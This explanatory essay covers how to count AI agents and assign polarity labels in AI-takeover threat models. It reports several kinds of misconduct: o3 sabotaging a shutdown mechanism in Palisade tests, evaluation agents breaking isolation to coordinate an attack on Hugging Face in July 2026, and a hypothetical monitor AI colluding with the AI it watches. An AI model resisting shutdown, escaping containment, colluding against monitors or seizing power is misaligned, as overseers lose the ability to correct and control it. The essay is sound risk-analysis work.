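# How to represent a changing number of AI agents in threat taxonomies and scenario models

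## What a polarity label says, and how the number of agents can change

Writers on catastrophic AI risk often classify scenarios by polarity, the number of independent centres of power. These centres are usually AI systems or groups of AI systems. Most classifications offer two values, "unipolar" for scenarios that one AI dominates and "multipolar" for those with several centres. The label works well as long as the number of centres stays the same. But AI systems might copy themselves, merge, stop cooperating or destroy one another, and whoever assigns the label must then decide which part of the scenario it describes.

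Suppose twelve companies have deployed about forty thousand AI agents to run warehouses, write software, trade and manage power grids. No single agent has much influence. Then one company's research system finds a way to improve its own design. Within a few months it controls most of the world's computing power and has disabled competing agents, and no government can stop it. It runs a copy of itself on each of several continents to manage its operations there. The copies work on different problems and receive different updates, and after some years they no longer agree on what to do. Three of them become rivals, each with its own territory and factories, and none can defeat the others. Humans have had no say in these events since the takeover.

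Whether this scenario counts as unipolar or multipolar depends on which published definition is used. It had forty thousand agents in the first month, one system at the takeover and three at the end. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry by Arnold and Dakara on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. A single AI did take over here, so the scenario is not multipolar by that definition. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases the distinction on whether one artificial superintelligence or several will shape the future. Three rivals will do most of the shaping from now on, so the scenario is multipolar by that definition.

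### Where the words come from

Polarity is a term from international relations that describes how power is distributed among states. A system with one dominant state is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. The Cold War is the standard example of bipolarity. After the Soviet Union dissolved, many scholars called the system unipolar, with the United States as the dominant state, but they now disagree about whether it still is.

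People tend to overlook two features of this older usage when they apply the words to AI. Political scientists attach the label to a period, so the years from 1945 to today don't need a single label. Unipolarity is also a fairly modest claim, because it means only that the leading state has no equally powerful competitor. That state need not control what everyone else does.

The stronger sense of "unipolar" used in writing about AI comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten.

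Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then proposed a mechanism. In a passage that *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) quotes and disputes, the first project to reach superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and can make its lead permanent by disabling its competitors. Bostrom expected an AI to be less restrained than a human organisation with the same advantage, which might hold back because of confusion or poor coordination among its members, for example. The 2022 paper accepts that a large enough advantage would lead to a singleton but denies that anyone is certain to gain such an advantage.

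*Superintelligence*, which popularised the contrast between one AI and several, also has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, in which several superintelligent systems compete. In that chapter, the number of systems can change. The schedule of the online *Superintelligence reading group* has a week on multipolar scenarios and, two weeks later, one on "Post-transition formation of a singleton". According to a reader's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 11* (2020), Bostrom considered two ways several systems could become one. A second technological leap could give one competitor a decisive advantage, or the competitors could unite by treaty.

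### Three configurations

Most scenarios pass through one or more of three configurations. In a single-system configuration, one AI decides the outcome. In a multipolar configuration a few powerful AIs do, and each has to reckon with the others. In a population-level configuration very many AIs produce the outcome together and no one of them is decisive: take any single agent away and events would go much the same. The centres of power in all three are AIs, or groups of AIs, unless humans are named. (What counts as one AI is a question of its own, since a thousand copies of one model might be a thousand agents or a single one.)

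Many writers distinguish only two cases. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog post, contrasts futures in which one artificial general intelligence controls everything with futures in which large numbers of AIs hold roughly equivalent power. The three rivals at the end of the invented scenario fit neither description well. Their world is closer to a standoff between great powers than to a crowded market, and the two need different analysis because a single defection or bargain can transform a standoff.

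The scheme in Takahashi (2023), *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, is much closer to the three configurations. It consists of a singleton, a multipolar scenario, an "ecosystem" of many interdependent agents, and an upper-bound scenario in which machines never learn to operate without human instructions. The ecosystem would be impossible to shut down, like the Internet or the power grid today, because too much human activity would depend on it.

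Takahashi's categories, however, are predictions about what the technology permits, while the configurations describe how things stand at a given time. In the ecosystem scenario, machine intelligence stops improving before any agent can gain a decisive advantage. In a population-level configuration, a decisive advantage can still emerge. The forty thousand agents of the invented scenario were in a population-level configuration until a single system broke away from the rest.

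"Single-system" and "singleton" also mean different things. A democratic world republic would be a singleton on Bostrom's definition, even with billions of people inside it pursuing their own goals. So would a world in which all advanced cultures had come to share the same values. Conversely, the research system in the invented scenario defeated every outside competitor but was not a singleton in the full sense, because it could not control its own copies.

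### Three moments

A polarity label can describe the start of a scenario, its decisive moment or its end state. The start is the situation before anything in the scenario has shifted the balance of power. The decisive moment, or point of no return, is when humans lose the ability to prevent or reverse the catastrophe. The end state is the lasting arrangement of power that follows.

| Moment | The invented scenario at that moment | Configuration |
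|---|---|---|
| Start | Forty thousand agents from twelve companies | Population-level |
| Decisive moment | One research system that no government can stop | Single-system |
| End state | Three rival successors, none able to defeat the others | Multipolar |

The right-hand column, together with the events that lead from each row to the next, is the scenario's polarity path.

The decisive moment is the hardest of the three to date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control". People could run out of clear paths well before recovery became impossible, so analysts using different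 definitions may give the same catastrophe different dates. The *Singapore Consensus* also counts cases in which humans cede control passively, or in which AI systems gradually accrue economic, cultural and governmental influence. In such cases, there may be no particular day on which control is lost, so the decisive moment is better recorded as an interval. Neither document ties loss of control to a particular number of systems.

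A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to overcome all opposition. Takahashi quotes Bostrom's wording, a level of advantage "sufficient to enable complete world domination", and tightens it to having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. This standard is demanding because a system could win every actual contest and still lack a countermeasure to some move that nobody tried.

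In the invented scenario, an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage at the same moment that humans pass the point of no return, but either can happen without the other. An AI might hold such an advantage while it still obeys the people who built it, and those people could then still avert a catastrophe. Humans can also pass the point of no return with no single AI in the lead. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the risk that matters is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, and that many misaligned systems of comparable capability, competing and coordinating with each other, could cause it just as one could.

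The definition of the end state also requires it to be "lasting", and it is uncertain which outcomes would last. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that classifies the possible outcomes, rates a singleton as overwhelmingly likely to be stable, whereas a multipolar arrangement "could persist stably, or could ultimately produce a singleton". If this is right, a split after a takeover should be rare, and the invented scenario is unusual. The argument is strong for a winner that controls its own parts but weaker for one that has spread itself over many copies. Calling the three-way standoff an end state assumes that none of the three will later defeat or absorb the others.

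### Events that change the count

Six kinds of event change the number of agents, the number of centres of power, or both.

- Entry: a company, a state or an existing AI deploys a new system that is powerful enough to matter.
- Copying: a system or its operator starts another instance of the same software, which adds a running system at once but adds a centre of power only if the copy acts independently.
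- Splitting: one agent becomes two or more that pursue separate aims and no longer answer to a common authority.
- Merging: two or more agents become one, and the parts can no longer leave.
- Forming or leaving a coalition: separate agents begin to act together while each keeps the ability to part, or one of them uses that ability.
- Elimination: one agent destroys, disables or permanently shuts out another.

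One of these events often leads to another, and the consequences of copying are the hardest to foresee. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers software that emulates human brains closely enough to replace human workers. Such emulations would be cheap to copy, and the copies would then diverge, which suggests that they would split into separate agents. But Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would also favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A thousand copies could therefore end up as a thousand agents or as one very large one, and an observer could not tell which from the copying alone.

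Merging and coalition are easy to confuse in a written scenario. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 forecast in story form, as assuming that the AI of a fictional American company either takes over the world or "merges and forms a coalition" with its strongest Chinese rival. A merger leaves one agent, with nobody left to break the agreement, but a coalition leaves two that could later quarrel, perhaps with consequences for any humans who remain.

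A rival AI programme that is forced to close reduces the number of agents just as one that is physically destroyed does. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) discusses the view that whoever first develops superintelligence could use a decisive strategic advantage to forcibly stop all other AI programmes and make its dominance permanent. Some who hold this view expect the contest to end without a disabling strike or even the threat of one.

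The configuration can also change while the number of agents stays the same. Takahashi describes how an agent might gain a temporary lead in resources by chance and turn it into a decisive strategic advantage before the others catch up. The competitors would still exist but would no longer matter. In the invented scenario, too, the research system outgrew its competitors before it disabled them, so an analyst who watched only the number of agents would have noticed the change late.

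### Four tools that need a number

People who work with AI scenarios mostly use four kinds of tool, and each requires its user to state in some way how many agents there are. A taxonomy sorts risks or scenarios into classes, so that analysts can look for gaps and match each class with countermeasures. A crux map shows the questions a debate depends on and how their answers affect each other, sometimes with probabilities attached. An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many actors follow rules, and modellers use it to study the overall pattern their interactions produce. A scenario matrix sorts possible futures into a grid by two or more variables, so that planners can test a policy against each cell.

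*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, one of which is polarity. A risk's polarity is either single-agent or multi-agent. Multi-agent risks arise from interactions between several parties, and the cause of the harm cannot be traced back to a single agent. Chin's countermeasures for multi-agent risks include mapping the interactions between agents, building infrastructure for AI agents and modelling threats to multi-agent systems. Chin lists no countermeasures specific to the single-agent value.

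One value is enough for some risks. Chin labels chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk single-agent, and the accompanying pathway runs from a model with dangerous capabilities, through the release of an agent such as a pathogen, to mass casualties. The number of AI systems plays no part in that pathway. The invented scenario is harder to label. "Single-agent" seems correct because the research system caused the takeover alone, but that label drops the mapping of interactions, which might have shown one system gaining on the other forty thousand while there was still time to act. Chin also uses a third value, "variable", for dimensions that are not specifically relevant to a risk. Using it here would imply that polarity hardly matters in a scenario where it changes twice.

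## Deciding what counts as one agent

The number of agents in the scenario can change because of events or because the analyst changes how agents are counted. After the winning system copies itself to several continents, counting by trained model still gives one AI, while counting by running copy gives several from the first day, long before the copies disagree about anything. A timeline that counts models up to the takeover and running copies after it will show a split on a day when the system only started more copies of itself.

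Writers can easily switch between ways of counting by accident, because each seems natural for some part of the story. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate this with a household in 2030 whose owner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a cluster of small open-source agents to examine the router. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because one of the AIs had used a defence contractor's network. It is hard to say which AI was responsible, or even how many there were. The assistant and its copies alone could be counted as one agent or eighteen.

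### Candidate units

The trained model is the set of parameters ("weights") that training produces, and a developer can run many copies of it. The copies share abilities, habits and flaws, so counting them as one agent suits questions about common failures, because a hidden defect in one copy is probably in all of them. That count misleads when the copies have different goals. Arbel and colleagues point out that a goal can be "indexical", meaning it counts as achieved only if the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend reaches the top. Two copies of a model with indexical goals would be separate in the same way.

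There is a little experimental evidence that some current models may give weight to the survival of their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. But the prompt also said that they would never run again, so they could have been reacting to the threat of permanent shutdown.

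The running copy is the easiest unit to count from logs. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a paper on how AI populations might grow, counts active AI systems rather than machines, processes or server requests. Copying a model's weights adds to the population only if it produces another active system that can help to add more. A controller and its subagents (the helpers it starts and directs) count as one unit when they act as one system. This exception is sensible, but someone has to judge whether the eighteen assistants in the household were acting as one system. The population can also grow by recruiting systems that already run elsewhere, so the count may rise even when no new copy starts.

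An analyst who counts developers or projects is identifying who is responsible for each AI. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identification and compare it to the rules that make banks find out who is behind a transaction. This unit works while developers can still switch off their systems, because the systems' power is then also the developers' power. It fails once developers lose that ability. In the invented scenario, an analyst counting by company would record a victory for a firm that had lost control of its own research system.

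"Thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. Arbel and colleagues explain why it matters with the example of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both. If two AIs in a scenario share goals in this way, disabling one of them removes some resources but leaves the number of opponents unchanged.

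However, goals are hard to observe. Two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. An AI might also receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original is left, with no obvious point at which it became a different agent. Even when goals are known, counting agents by their goals can mislead, because two systems on different networks could have exactly the same goal but no way to find each other.

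The last option is to count a group that acts together as one agent. This is useful because the group's joint action produces the outcome, regardless of how its members are built or what they want. But agents can behave alike without coordinating. Thousands of trading programs may sell within the same minute because they all react to the same price, and counting them as one agent would wrongly suggest that they coordinated.

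Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create a unit called the "algorithmic corporation", a registered entity with human owners that AIs would run and that could hold property, including computing power. They predict that the surviving corporations would come to behave as coherent agents, because AI managers would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and badly organised corporations would run out of money. This prediction is plausible for an economy of law-abiding AIs, but a takeover scenario is usually about an AI that steals or hides its resources, and the register would not include that AI.

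Another proposal is to measure the total cognitive work that all relevant systems do instead of counting individuals. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers both measures. Measuring cognitive work avoids the problem of how to count cloned and forked systems, but it depends heavily on estimates of how much of the hardware is in use. It cannot replace the unit in a polarity label, because polarity concerns how rivals divide such resources between them. Once an analyst has decided who the rivals are, however, it can be used to calculate each rival's share.

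For most catastrophe scenarios, the best unit is a group of AIs that share a goal or cannot separate, because it predicts who will oppose whom. Running copies are a better unit for modelling replication, trained models for shared defects, and developers for liability. Deciding when a group has become a single agent is harder than choosing the unit.

### When a coalition counts as one agent

To tell whether a group is still a coalition or has become one agent, an analyst can ask whether the members can leave, whether they share a goal, and whether one of them can act for all. These criteria often conflict, so the test also has to specify which one takes priority.

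Whether members can leave in practice matters most. Hungary announced in November 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and within days Soviet troops had removed its government. An AI that is nominally free to withdraw but runs on hardware that another AI controls is in a similar position. In a count of polarity, such a bloc is one centre of power for as long as the coercion works, though a careful coder will also note that some members have their own goals and would leave if they could.

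A shared goal can make a group one agent even when every member is free to leave. Agreement on a plan is weak evidence of a shared goal, because allies with different aims often agree on plans. Better evidence is how members act when the group's interest conflicts with their own. An AI copy that lets other copies shut it down so that they can use its hardware is behaving like part of a larger agent. If it asks for something in return, it is bargaining, as a separate agent would.

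Shared command is the weakest evidence that a group is one agent. NATO's supreme commander can direct forces from many countries, but each country remains a separate state that can withdraw from the alliance. Similarly, an AI that gives orders to a hundred others may have only the authority they allow it. A group should count as one agent if its members cannot in practice leave, or if they share a final goal so fully that none would gain by leaving. Otherwise, its members should count separately.

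In the invented scenario, three years after the takeover, each copy controls its own territory and factories. The copies still follow a common plan sent out by the original system, but different updates have begun to change what they want. Their common command suggests one agent, but any copy could stop taking orders tomorrow, which suggests several. The count therefore depends on whether they share a goal, which has not yet been tested. Suppose that in the fourth year the plan requires one copy to hand over half its factories and it refuses. By this test, the copies count as one agent before the refusal and separate agents after it. Their goals must have begun to diverge earlier, so the split should be recorded as an interval, from the first differing update to the refusal. If the copy had handed over the factories without asking for anything in return, the group would have resembled one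 of Shulman's superorganisms and would still count as one agent.

### Head count and effective number

Once the units are settled, a plain head count treats a giant and a dwarf alike. Political scientists have the same difficulty with parliaments, where two large parties and six tiny ones do not behave like an eight-party system. Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera proposed a remedy in 1979, the effective number of parties. Applied to agents, it is one divided by the sum of the squared power shares:

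N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two units of power picked at random belong to the same agent. With four equal agents, that chance is a quarter, so N is 4, the same as the head count. When the shares are unequal, N is smaller than the head count.

If three AIs have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the squares of the shares add up to 0.38 (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), and N, the reciprocal of that sum, is 2.6. If the two largest AIs merge, the shares become 0.8 and 0.2, the squares add up to 0.68, and N falls to 1.5. If the two smallest merge instead, both remaining AIs have a share of 0.5 and N is 2.0. The head count drops from three to two in both cases, so it doesn't show whether one AI dominates or the two are evenly matched.

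A common alternative is to count only agents above a threshold. The table applies several counting rules to the merger of the two largest.

| Counting rule | Before: 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | After: 0.8, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent | 3 | 2 |
| Agents with at least 25% of power | 2 | 1 |
| Agents with at least 40% of power | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number | 2.6 | 1.5 |

An analyst with a 40% threshold would count one centre both before and after the merger. An analyst who moved the threshold from 25% to 40% halfway through would report a fall from two centres to one even if the three AIs had done nothing. The coalition test matters as much. If the two largest AIs form an alliance instead of merging, a coder who counts them separately gets an N of 2.6, while a coder who counts them as one agent gets 1.5.

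The effective number does not reliably show when one AI dominates. Suppose one AI holds 60% of all power and twenty others hold 2% each. The squares add up to 0.368, so N is 2.7, slightly higher than for the three AIs above, although one system now outweighs all the others together. N also cannot show whether a lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, which depends on what the leader can do with its share. A coder should therefore record the largest share alongside N. If the largest share is m, then N lies between 1/m and 1/m², so an AI with half of all power implies an N between 2 and 4, however the rest is divided.

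### Which capabilities to measure

Power is harder to count than seats in a parliament, and scholars of international relations have argued for decades about what should go into a state's share of it. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), listed size of population and territory, resource endowment, economic capability, military strength, political stability and competence. He held that a state's rank depends on all of these together, and thought common sense was enough to identify the great powers of a period. Others wanted a number, and the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on conflict, built an index that averages a state's share of the world total in population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

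China overtook the United States on that index in the 1990s, which many scholars regard as the high point of American unipolarity. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley attributed this result to the index's use of gross resources. A populous country needs much of its output to feed, police and protect its own people, and can use only the remainder against rivals. Nineteenth-century China had a larger economy than Britain but lost the Opium Wars. Beckley suggested multiplying GDP by GDP per head as a rough measure of net resources, which puts the United States far ahead. Other scholars object to counting resources of any kind, because they see power as getting others to do what they otherwise would not.

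Analysts of AI scenarios could easily repeat the quarrel over how to measure power. Running copies and computing power are gross quantities, like population and steel output. A project with a million copies may spend much of its effort checking their work, settling conflicts between them and obtaining electricity from people who could cut it off. A smaller system without those burdens might be stronger. The choice of measure also depends on the scenario, since the outcome may depend on control of laboratories in one and persuasive skill in another. There is no agreed index for AI, so a coder should name the capability used to calculate the shares and try a second one. If the configuration changes with the measure, the label reflects the choice of measure.

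### Coding the July 2026 incident

Different ways of counting agents can give very different totals, as a real case shows. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which many AI agents worked on separate tasks, each in its own isolated environment. Some of them found a way to communicate, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also published its own technical report that August.

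| Unit | At launch, from 7 July | On the message board, 8–13 July | In the attack, 11–13 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Tens of thousands | About 1,200 | About 700 |
| Trained model | At least two | Two | Two (about 95% and 5% of agents) |
| Developer | One | One | One |
| Set of goals | One per task | One per task, and a shared aim | Mostly the shared aim |
| Group acting together | None | One loose network with many teams | One coalition |

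The developer row never changes. The first row falls from tens of thousands to about 700, while the last rises from zero to one. An analyst could use these figures to describe the incident as the conduct of a crowd, a conspiracy or a single company, and each description would be accurate for the unit it uses.

The running-copy figures are cumulative. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours 76 had. OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and many of those agents joined later. About 1,200 agents took part at some time over five days, so that figure is not the size of the group at any one moment.

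Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack, but the other 500 did not all refuse. When the attack began, the board had 533 active members who had been there for at least four hours, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of these quickly joined. At most about 53 of these established members stayed out, so nearly all of the 500 must have stopped running earlier or arrived too late to count as established. The participation rate is 58% of all agents but above 90% of established members, and the second figure describes the group's cohesion far better.

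Both reports name the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to the internal model. If each model's share of the agents is used as a proxy for its share of power, shares of 0.95 and 0.05 give an effective number of 1.1. The proxy is crude because a few coordinators mattered much more than the average agent, but it shows how little the model with the smaller share adds.

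The 700 agents were a coalition under the coalition test. Members could decline to take part. One judged the activity malicious and kept away, and another limited what it was willing to do. Their goals overlapped but were not identical. Wijk and colleagues had AI classifiers tag the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. Of these, 97 were seeking information that all of them could use about the program that would mark their tasks, but only 21 showed an interest in helping the others. No agent could act for everyone. The most prominent coordinator of the earlier joint projects sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, agents could veto one another's plans, and some quarrelled over shared infrastructure.

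There is a reasonable case for calling them one agent. Most were copies of the same model, which OpenAI had trained to work with other agents, and many risked their own tasks to get information for the others. They also understood very terse messages from each other, perhaps because they were so alike. When the agent that had started the board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, it passed on its notes so that the newcomer could take over. If we count running copies, these are two agents, but if we count goals, they look much like one continuing project. Against this, one agent removed an experiment it had prepared for the group when the risk to its own task seemed too high, and another tried to delay a sacrifice it had promised. Some of the evidence of unity is also less reliable than it seems, because Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6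 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

The number of centres of power is a separate count from these. Most of the agents, including the leading coordinators, had stopped running by early on 12 July, many of them at the same moment and probably because of an external process. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI began blocking the evaluation on 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the attack. If a centre of power must be able to withstand its operators, there were no AI centres at any point, and the incident has no AI polarity. If the threshold is lower, such as the ability to compromise another company's servers, there was one centre if the coalition counts as a unit. If only single agents count, the number depends on how many could have compromised the servers alone, which is much harder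 to establish.

The choice of unit also determines when the incident ended. OpenAI describes a separate run on 19 July in which agents based on a third model, also internal, used material that the earlier agents had left behind. If each developer counts as one actor, the same actor was still at work. If each trained model counts as one, a new actor had entered. If each running copy counts as one, most of the earlier actors had been gone for a week.

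### Fixing the rule before coding

A coder should therefore write down the unit, the power threshold and the coalition test before reading the first scenario, and keep them the same throughout. For example, a coder could define a centre of power as a set of AI systems that cannot in practice separate, or would gain nothing by separating, and that together control at least a fifth of the world's computing power. The one-fifth is arbitrary, and another figure would do as long as it stays the same. If no AI reaches the threshold, the configuration is population-level when the AIs together determine the outcome. When humans still determine it, the scenario has no AI polarity yet.

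Some cases will remain ambiguous under any rule. For these, the coder can apply the rule both ways, for example counting the 700 agents as one and then as many, and see whether the label changes. If it does, the coder should record both labels. If a scenario shows that the rule is bad, the coder should change it and recode every earlier scenario, since mixing old and new codes would again show changes that never happened.

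## Choosing the moment the label describes

With a fixed counting rule, a coder can work out the configuration on any given day of a scenario, but someone still has to choose the day. Most writers choose it implicitly, through the wording of their definitions. Arnold and Dakara describe the decisive moment when they ask whether a single AI takes over or many do. *The polarity problem* asks who will shape the future, so it describes the end state. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* does not settle which moment it describes, since its world of many AIs may be a "stable-ish equilibrium" or only a long period before something else.

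### The start

People can observe the start of a scenario and can still change it. A regulator today can count the companies that train the most capable models and ask each one how many agents it runs. Nobody can do the same for the aftermath of a takeover. Some measures also work only if people begin early. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, gives the example of agreements to share power after artificial general intelligence arrives. Such an agreement needs several parties who each fear losing, and a party that is already far ahead has little reason to sign. It is therefore worth recording early whether there are still several comparable parties.

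The start of a scenario hardly distinguishes it from others. Almost any scenario that begins in the present opens with a handful of leading developers and many deployed agents, none of them powerful enough to decide the outcome. A coder who labels the start will therefore put a sudden takeover, a slow economic displacement and a war between AIs in the same class.

A label that describes the start of a scenario can also suggest the wrong outcome. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post about nations competing to build superintelligence, begins every scenario with several nuclear-armed states and allows three stable outcomes: one nation dominates, power stays divided, or humanity loses everything. Its author guesses that the leading project has a 2/3 chance of trying for dominance and that such an attempt has a 1/4 chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the probability of dominance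 without catastrophe is 1/6. A divided outcome has a 1/3 chance of being attempted and a 3/4 chance of then avoiding catastrophe, so its probability is 1/4. The remaining 58% is catastrophe.

An analyst who labels these futures by what the leader is trying to do will call two in three unipolar, but three in five of the futures that avoid catastrophe are multipolar. These numbers are one person's guesses, and the centres of power are nations, not AIs. But the gap between the early and late labels would appear whenever the two kinds of attempt fail at sufficiently different rates.

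### How several AIs could become one

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes a well-known argument that the number of agents might change after an early count. In the chapter on multipolar scenarios, he imagines that several powers emerge from the transition to machine superintelligence and asks how one of them, or all of them jointly, might still become a singleton.

A second breakthrough is one way a single project could become dominant after several have reached superintelligence. Suppose two projects become superintelligent a few days apart, and progress at that stage is slow enough that the gap gives the leader no decisive strategic advantage. Superintelligent researchers might then work thousands or millions of times faster than human ones, so the next major advance could take days, hours or minutes. At that speed, a lead of a few days could be decisive. Bostrom noted that this effect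 vanishes if ideas also leak to rivals that much faster. The outcome depends on how steep the second jump is compared with the pace of everything else at the time.

He also thought that the winner of a second race would be more likely to use its advantage. Its decision makers would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, and would see their options clearly. They would also have less to fear from retaliation, because digital minds can keep backups. Even a counterattack that destroyed nine-tenths of their population would hardly deter them if they could quickly restore the dead.

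The next route is organisational growth. Firms and states stop growing partly because their members have their own aims, and supervising them costs more as the organisation expands. If someone could build many agents with the same final goal, that cost would fall, and organisations could grow far beyond their present limits. Bostrom adopted Shulman's idea of superorganisms, but held that any agents with a common goal would work, whether or not they were copies. Copies of a single template would have a narrow range of talents, though training each copy differently could partly correct this. A government could also staff its police and army with copies of one carefully vetted, loyal mind. In a post he calls wildly speculative, Beren (2026) makes the related argument that high communication and coordination costs keep human organisations from growing into a single "supermind", and that AIs largely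 escape those costs.

The last route is a treaty. Powers that unite can avoid wars and arms races, but they have to check that everyone complies, punish those who don't, and agree on how to divide the gains. Bostrom gave the example of two people who could earn a dollar together but earn nothing because each insists on sixty cents. AIs might bargain differently, since some may be able to bind themselves irrevocably and prove it. The first to commit to accepting no less than 99% would leave the others to choose between 1% and nothing. An agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against the states that signed it would in effect be a singleton. Bostrom saw no clear reason why bargaining should long delay an agreement that was eventually going to be reached. Without an agreement, one faction might win a war, or the conflict might never end.

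Bostrom's argument shows why the configuration just after the transition should not be assumed to last, but not that several AIs would become one. He allowed that the same changes might break up large powers, and that inspectors might find digital weapons research harder to detect than nuclear reactors.

It also leaves open when the decisive moment occurs. Suppose humans still control both projects when they reach superintelligence, and one of the AIs escapes after making the second breakthrough and defeats everyone. The decisive moment then has a single-system configuration. Suppose instead that both AIs escape at the outset. The decisive moment is then multipolar, and the second breakthrough only reduces the number of winners from two to one. One AI wins in both versions, but the people trying to prevent this face one opponent in the first and two in the second.

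### The decisive moment

The number of AIs taking part in a takeover matters more to anyone trying to stop it than the number before or after. Carlsmith develops this in a later essay on when AIs would have reason to seek power. He writes that much of the classic literature assumes one superintelligent AI with a decisive strategic advantage. He treats that as the extreme case of a broader class, "global vulnerability conditions", in which humanity keeps its power only because its restrictions on AIs are working, because the AIs choose not to seize power, or because of some mixture of the two.

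Within that class he separates power-seeking by one AI from power-seeking by several, and separates several AIs that work together from several that go rogue independently. These cases call for different defences. Suppose a company uses one AI to monitor another. The monitor has no dangerous options, and the AI it watches would be caught if it acted alone. If the two collude, the monitor approves harmful actions it has detected, and nobody is warned. If the company has classified the threat as "single-system", it may test each model alone, find that neither could escape, and deploy them together. If it expects collusion, it will watch the communication between them and try to give them different incentives.

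When AIs go rogue independently, the defenders' main advantage is the time between cases. If one developer's AI goes rogue in March and another's in November, people have eight months to learn from the first case. A takeover in this scenario succeeds only if enough AIs go rogue within a short period, which is more likely if developers train them with similar methods.

The number of AIs involved in a takeover also affects how capable each must be. A lone AI has to overcome everyone, including all the other AIs. Members of a group can pool their abilities, so each can be weaker, and a regulator's safety threshold calibrated to one dominant system may be too high for a group. But a takeover by a group requires more things to go wrong. Carlsmith says a forecaster would have to explain why all the relevant AIs are misaligned, how they coordinate, why a bargain among themselves is worthwhile when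 each must share the gains, and why they prefer it to a bargain that includes some humans.

An AI's willingness to take risks changes too. An AI that can easily take over the world by many different methods can ignore the consequences of failure, because it will almost certainly succeed. Safeguards that merely lower the odds of success do little against such an AI, but they can deter one that might fail and has to weigh what happens if it is caught.

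Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to avoid a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, but largely because other powerful AIs would help contain it. Humanity would then depend on those other AIs, and avoiding the wider kind of vulnerability will be much harder. Defending against a single-system scenario this way can therefore create the conditions for a multipolar one, and a label that describes only the start of the scenario would not show that change.

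Anyone who labels scenarios with Carlsmith's categories has to account for how he counts AIs. He treats each running copy of a model as a separate AI, though he admits that this will probably have some odd consequences. A takeover by a hundred copies of one model is therefore multilateral under his scheme, but single-system under the coalition test if the copies fully share a final goal.

### Scenarios without a clear turning point

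The main difficulty with labelling the decisive moment is that some catastrophes may not have one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which no AI plots against anyone. They argue that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. AI removes that dependence. A firm that insists on human oversight loses to one that doesn't. Workers earn less and so have less influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

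Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. People might use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that replace them can spend their profits on influencing the state. The economy may also be growing quickly, so people could become richer in absolute terms while losing their say over what it is for. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this prosperity might hide the loss of influence.

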